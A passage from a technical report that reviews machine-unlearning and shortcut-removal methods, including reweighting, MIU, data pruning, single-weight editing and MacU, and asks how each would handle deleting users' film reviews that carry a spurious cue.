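"Collapse" is also not quite the right word for what ascent did to the gender classifier, whose accuracy fell to 17.3%. With two labels, a model that had lost all useful features would score about 50%. This one gives the opposite answer most of the time, so it still uses the features but has reversed which label they indicate, much as a trigger can shift to the other class. For age, the plot used to illustrate collapse shows ascent blurring the groups together, yet ascent barely lowered accuracy in the results table. The plot may come from a harsher run.

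DLFD moves the retained reviews' representations away from those of the deleted reviews, which all contain Spielberg's name. This could remove traces of the name from the retained representations while leaving their labels unchanged. The model would then learn to rely on the name less than a retrained model does.

*Debiasing Machine Unlearning with Counterfactual Examples* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two sources of bias. The first is uneven deletion. If most of the rabbit photographs left after deletion have grass in the background, the model may start to use grass as a cue for rabbits. The second is the unlearning algorithm. If it relabels rabbits as eagles, the model has to learn a feature that rabbits and eagles share, which is likely to be a new shortcut.

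An image classifier retrained without the class "rabbit" labelled 37% of rabbits as hamsters, 26% as mice and 19% as squirrels. One method tries to imitate this behaviour using counterfactual examples, which are inputs changed just enough to cross into another class. For each deleted photograph, it builds a counterfactual by swapping in a matching region from a similar animal, then trains the model to treat the photograph and its counterfactual alike. To counter uneven deletion, it also treats the half of each image with the smallest gradients as background and the rest as the object, and trains the model with averaged backgrounds.

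The first part suits forgetting whole classes, but it would fail on sentiment. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, crowd workers edited reviews into counterfactual examples with the opposite label, so training a model to treat a deleted favourable review like its unfavourable edit amounts to flipping the label. The second part could be useful for sentiment, but if deletion has made a cue stronger in the retained data, a retrained model would learn the stronger cue, while this method would discourage the model from learning it.

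### When most deletions come from one group

De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, cite research in which wealthier and better-educated people were more likely to request deletion. They define a group as a combination of a label and another attribute, such as blond men. When they deleted images from CelebA until blond men fell from 0.8% of the training data to 0.1%, accuracy on that group dropped by about 20%. In the same experiment, the share of non-blond women fell from 44% to 7%, but accuracy on that group dropped only mildly.

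The retrained model suffers this loss too, so closeness to the retrained model can't be the only goal here. De Min and colleagues want to remove the deleted images while keeping the original accuracy on every group. Their simplest solution is to retrain and sample the remaining members of each group $g$ more often, in proportion to

$$\alpha_g = \frac{\text{number in group } g \text{ before deletion}}{\text{number in group } g \text{ after deletion}}.$$

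Suppose users delete 80 of the 100 hostile Oscar reviews. Ordinary retraining raises the counting model's prediction for "Oscar" from 90% to 97.8%. With reweighting, each of the 20 remaining hostile reviews counts five times, so the prediction returns to 90% and the shortcut is as strong as it was before the deletion. If users delete 850 favourable reviews, the other 50 count 18 times each, which also restores the 90% prediction but makes the model more likely to memorise those reviews.

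Reweighting keeps one fact about the deleted data, the number of examples in each group. This count is unlikely to expose anyone in a group of 900, but it could expose someone in a group of three.

De Min and colleagues compared reweighting with group-DRO, a standard method that concentrates training on the group with the highest error. Reweighting avoided two problems with group-DRO, which lowered test accuracy by 5.8% on FairFace, a set of face photographs, and could raise accuracy on the forget set.

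For companies that want to avoid retraining, they propose MIU. It lowers the mutual information between the model's representations $Z$ and the groups $G$ in the forget set:

$$I(Z;G) = H(G) - H(G \mid Z).$$

MIU lowers the mutual information $I(Z;G) = H(G) - H(G \mid Z)$, where $H(G)$ is the uncertainty about an example's group and $H(G \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once its representation is known. The MIU paper shows that this is equivalent to gradient ascent on a classifier that predicts the group. Since the group includes the label, this also reduces the information the representation carries about the label, so MIU adds a term that keeps the mutual information near its original level, and reweights the retained data. It outperformed SalUn, SCRUB and a third method on CelebA, Waterbirds and FairFace, both at unlearning and at preserving accuracy across groups.

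*FaLW* reports that existing unlearning methods make systematic errors when a few classes dominate the forget set. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* that testing language models on randomly chosen data can miss the people whose data are most exposed.

### Deleting examples to remove a shortcut

Some researchers use unlearning to remove a shortcut cue. They put the examples that contain it in the forget set, even if no one has asked for those examples to be deleted.

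In an early attempt at unlearning, *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* trained networks for 70 epochs on data that included a few examples with a planted pattern, then for another 70 epochs without those examples. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before. Estimating those examples' influence as a group and subtracting it did no better.

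*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* tested a stronger cue on CIFAR-10. The researchers put a red patch in the top-left corner of half the bird images, trained the last layer of a ResNet-18, and then tried to make the model unlearn the patched birds. The table includes a version of LoRA that raises the error on the forget set. The counterfactual method fine-tunes the model on images with the patch masked. The last column shows the percentage reduction in the measured bias gap, which presumably compares images with and without the patch.

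| Method | Patched birds | Retained images | Test images | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 87.4% | 85.5% | – |
| Retraining | 14.1% | 83.1% | 75.7% | 83% |
| Gradient ascent | 45.3% | 85.8% | 78.3% | −9% |
| LoRA | 48.7% | 84.8% | 79.0% | 30% |
| SCRUB | 45.3% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 22% |
| Counterfactual | 74.7% | 85.8% | 80.4% | −35% |

Gradient ascent and the counterfactual method widened the gap. The researchers suggest that masking the patch only on birds made its absence a new cue. They consider LoRA the best choice for a cue confined to one spot, although it closed less than a third of the gap.

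The retrained model is a strange reference point. Although half the bird images stayed in its training data, it recognised only 14% of the patched birds, and its test accuracy fell by almost ten percentage points. Birds make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a drop that large is consistent with the model failing to recognise nearly all of them. One figure caption in the paper describes forgetting the whole class, and the experiment may have come closer to that than to removing half of it.

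Very low accuracy in the forget-set column isn't evidence that the model has stopped using the patch as a shortcut, because a model that doesn't use the patch should be about as accurate on patched birds as on other birds.

The same study's CelebA experiment shows how misleading fairness scores can be. The task was to classify whether a person was smiling, and the bias was a correlation between smiling and gender. Gradient ascent reduced the two measured gaps between men and women by 97% and 98% and ranked first on the study's combined score, but test accuracy fell from 94.2% to 50.9%. That is close to guessing, which produces no gap between groups because it is equally inaccurate for all of them.

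Deleting every example with a shortcut cue may be unnecessary. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trace shortcuts mainly to a few of these examples. They point out that earlier studies used very strong cues, such as one present in 97% of a class, which makes the affected examples easy to find. Their method is also meant for weaker, unidentified cues. It removes the small share of training examples that are hardest to learn and trains a network on the rest.

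In the Spielberg data, the few influential examples might be favourable reviews whose wording gives little sign of the opinion, because the model then has to rely mostly on the name to predict the label. If the user wrote several of them, deleting the user's 100 reviews could weaken the shortcut more than one would expect from their number alone.

*Better than Balancing* uses data attribution, the family of techniques that includes datamodels, to find and remove the training examples that contribute most to the shortcut. However, removing the wrong examples can make bias worse. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing pruning methods, which aim to reduce the computation needed for training, can produce highly biased classifiers.

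### How many reviews decide one prediction?

Two studies of sentiment data address the narrower question of how few training examples a company would have to change to reverse one prediction. Both use logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with either word counts or BERT's representations as input.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, estimate how much a model's prediction would change without each training example. They add examples to a list, starting with the most influential, until the total estimated change is enough to reverse the prediction, then retrain without those examples to check. An improved version repeats the search within the list to shorten it.

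With word counts, the improved version found a list of training sentences for 78% of the film-review test sentences. The lists averaged 151 sentences, and removing them reversed the prediction in nearly every case. For tweets, it found lists for 99% of the test examples. These lists averaged 177 training examples, and removing them reversed 91% of the predictions.

A single training example is sometimes enough to support a shortcut. The classifier wrongly labelled a favourable sentence about a plot involving sex, drugs and show tunes as negative because of one hostile training sentence that also mentioned sex and drugs but was about a different film. Without that training sentence, the classifier would have labelled the favourable one correctly.

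Flipping a prediction takes fewer changes when training examples are relabelled rather than removed. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023), it took an average of 139 relabellings or 637 removals on a set of 6,920 film-review sentences, and 49 relabellings or 412 removals on hate speech. The film-review removal figure is four times the one in the earlier paper, so these averages depend heavily on the setup and the test sentences.

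The mathematics of logistic regression explains most of the difference. If the model gives a training example with features $x$ a probability $p$ of its current label, the example pulls on the weights with strength $(1-p)\,x$. Removing it takes away that pull. Changing its label also adds a pull of $p\,x$ in the opposite direction, so the total change is

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,x = x.$$

Relabelling a review therefore pushes the weights $1/(1-p)$ times as hard as removing it, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the original label. The push is five times as hard at $p = 0.8$, which is close to the ratio for film reviews, and 20 times as hard for a favourable Spielberg review at $p = 0.95$. This comparison covers only the initial push, but it shows why flipping a review's label is a poor substitute for deleting the review when the model predicts the original label with confidence.

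The relabelling study also tested the method on a shortcut planted in loan records rather than text. The researchers gave 40% of applicants an arbitrary "tag X" and changed the labels of 90% of the creditworthy tagged applicants to "default". For misclassified applicants with the tag, 60% of the examples on the lists came from the altered records, compared with 23% for other misclassified applicants. The lists can therefore help find the examples behind a shortcut without anyone marking them first.

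The two studies suggest that correctly removing reviews after a deletion request can reverse predictions on other reviews. However, the lists contain the most influential examples for one chosen prediction, so removing an ordinary user's 100 reviews should have less effect than removing 100 examples from such a list.

### Editing weights and neurons

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change just one weight. They treat the cue as if it were a class. First they copy the network, freeze everything except its last layer, and train the copy to recognise the cue. Then they look for the connection that matters most for recognising it, using the score

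$$\Gamma^c(e) = \frac{H(\mathcal{G}(e))}{H(\mathcal{A}(e))}\;\mathcal{G}^c(e)\,\mathcal{A}^c(e).$$

For a connection $e$, $\mathcal{A}^c$ is the total activation that examples of the cue $c$ produce, and $\mathcal{G}^c$ is the total size of their gradients. The entropies $H$ measure how evenly activations and gradients are spread over all classes. A connection scores highly if few classes activate it but changing it would affect many. The method replaces the weight of a high-scoring connection with a value calculated to cancel the connection's contribution to recognising the cue.

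The user can also choose a partial change. Hakemi and colleagues argue that this matters because a cue can be useful, as a sea background is for recognising seagulls. They report matching or beating leading methods without needing images marked with both label and cue. The copy still needs examples of the cue to learn from, so someone has to know what the cue is. A single weight is also unlikely to carry most of the influence of a name in a large language model, where many neurons usually respond to the same word.

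*Unlearning the Spurious Correlations for Improving Generalization of Language Models*, by Sun, Tan and colleagues, presents MacU, a method that edits neurons in sentiment classifiers. It starts from two lists of words. The first has about 8,000 words that genuinely indicate a sentiment label, picked by ChatGPT and checked by three people. The second has the spurious words for each label, which are the genuine words for the other label plus words such as "where", "he" and "woman".

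MacU then finds the words that get the most attention when the model makes a prediction. It measures how much each neuron affects the overlap between these words and each list. It gives neurons tied only to spurious words a value of zero. Many neurons are tied to both genuine and spurious words, and for these it searches for values that maximise the overlap with genuine words minus the overlap with spurious ones.

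The researchers trained BERT on SST-2 and tested it on five sets of reviews. Human-CAD contains edited reviews from Kaushik and colleagues, and Contrast is another set of deliberately difficult examples.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Human-CAD | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.3% | 84.0% | 86.5% | 74.1% | 70.9% |
| BERT with MacU | 90.5% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 80.2% | 75.4% |

The gains are largest where shortcuts should reduce accuracy most, and ordinary accuracy does not fall. But the IMDb and Human-CAD test sets have only 487 reviews each, so the gains amount to about 18 and 29 more correctly classified reviews. For GLM-4-9B, the largest of the newer language models tested, average accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.8%. The researchers' own measure of reliance on spurious words fell only from 0.91 to 0.87 in BERT, even though the search is designed to directly lower a similar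 quantity.

MacU's weak point is its word lists. The published sample of genuinely positive words includes "award", so MacU might protect the link between awards and praise that a company wanted to remove. The lists also count "fail" as spurious in a positive review, although "never fails to charm" is praise.

The methods that avoid retraining on the full dataset differ in what a company has to supply:

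| Method | Information about the bias | Retained data | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodel matching | None | Yes | Images |
| Sharded training | None | Yes, for affected shards | Applies to any kind of data |
| DLFD | None | Yes | Face images |
| Counterfactual examples | Similar classes; sensitive attributes for tables | Yes | Images and tables |
| MIU | Group of every example | Yes | Images |
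| Single-weight editing | Examples of the cue | Not for retraining | Images |
| MacU | Lists of genuine and spurious words | Some text, to locate neurons | Sentiment and inference |

MacU is the only one of these methods for which this report describes published sentiment tests. It changes how a model responds to words but doesn't remove any review's influence. A company required to delete the 100 Spielberg reviews would have to adapt one of the image methods, train on shards from the start, or retrain the model.
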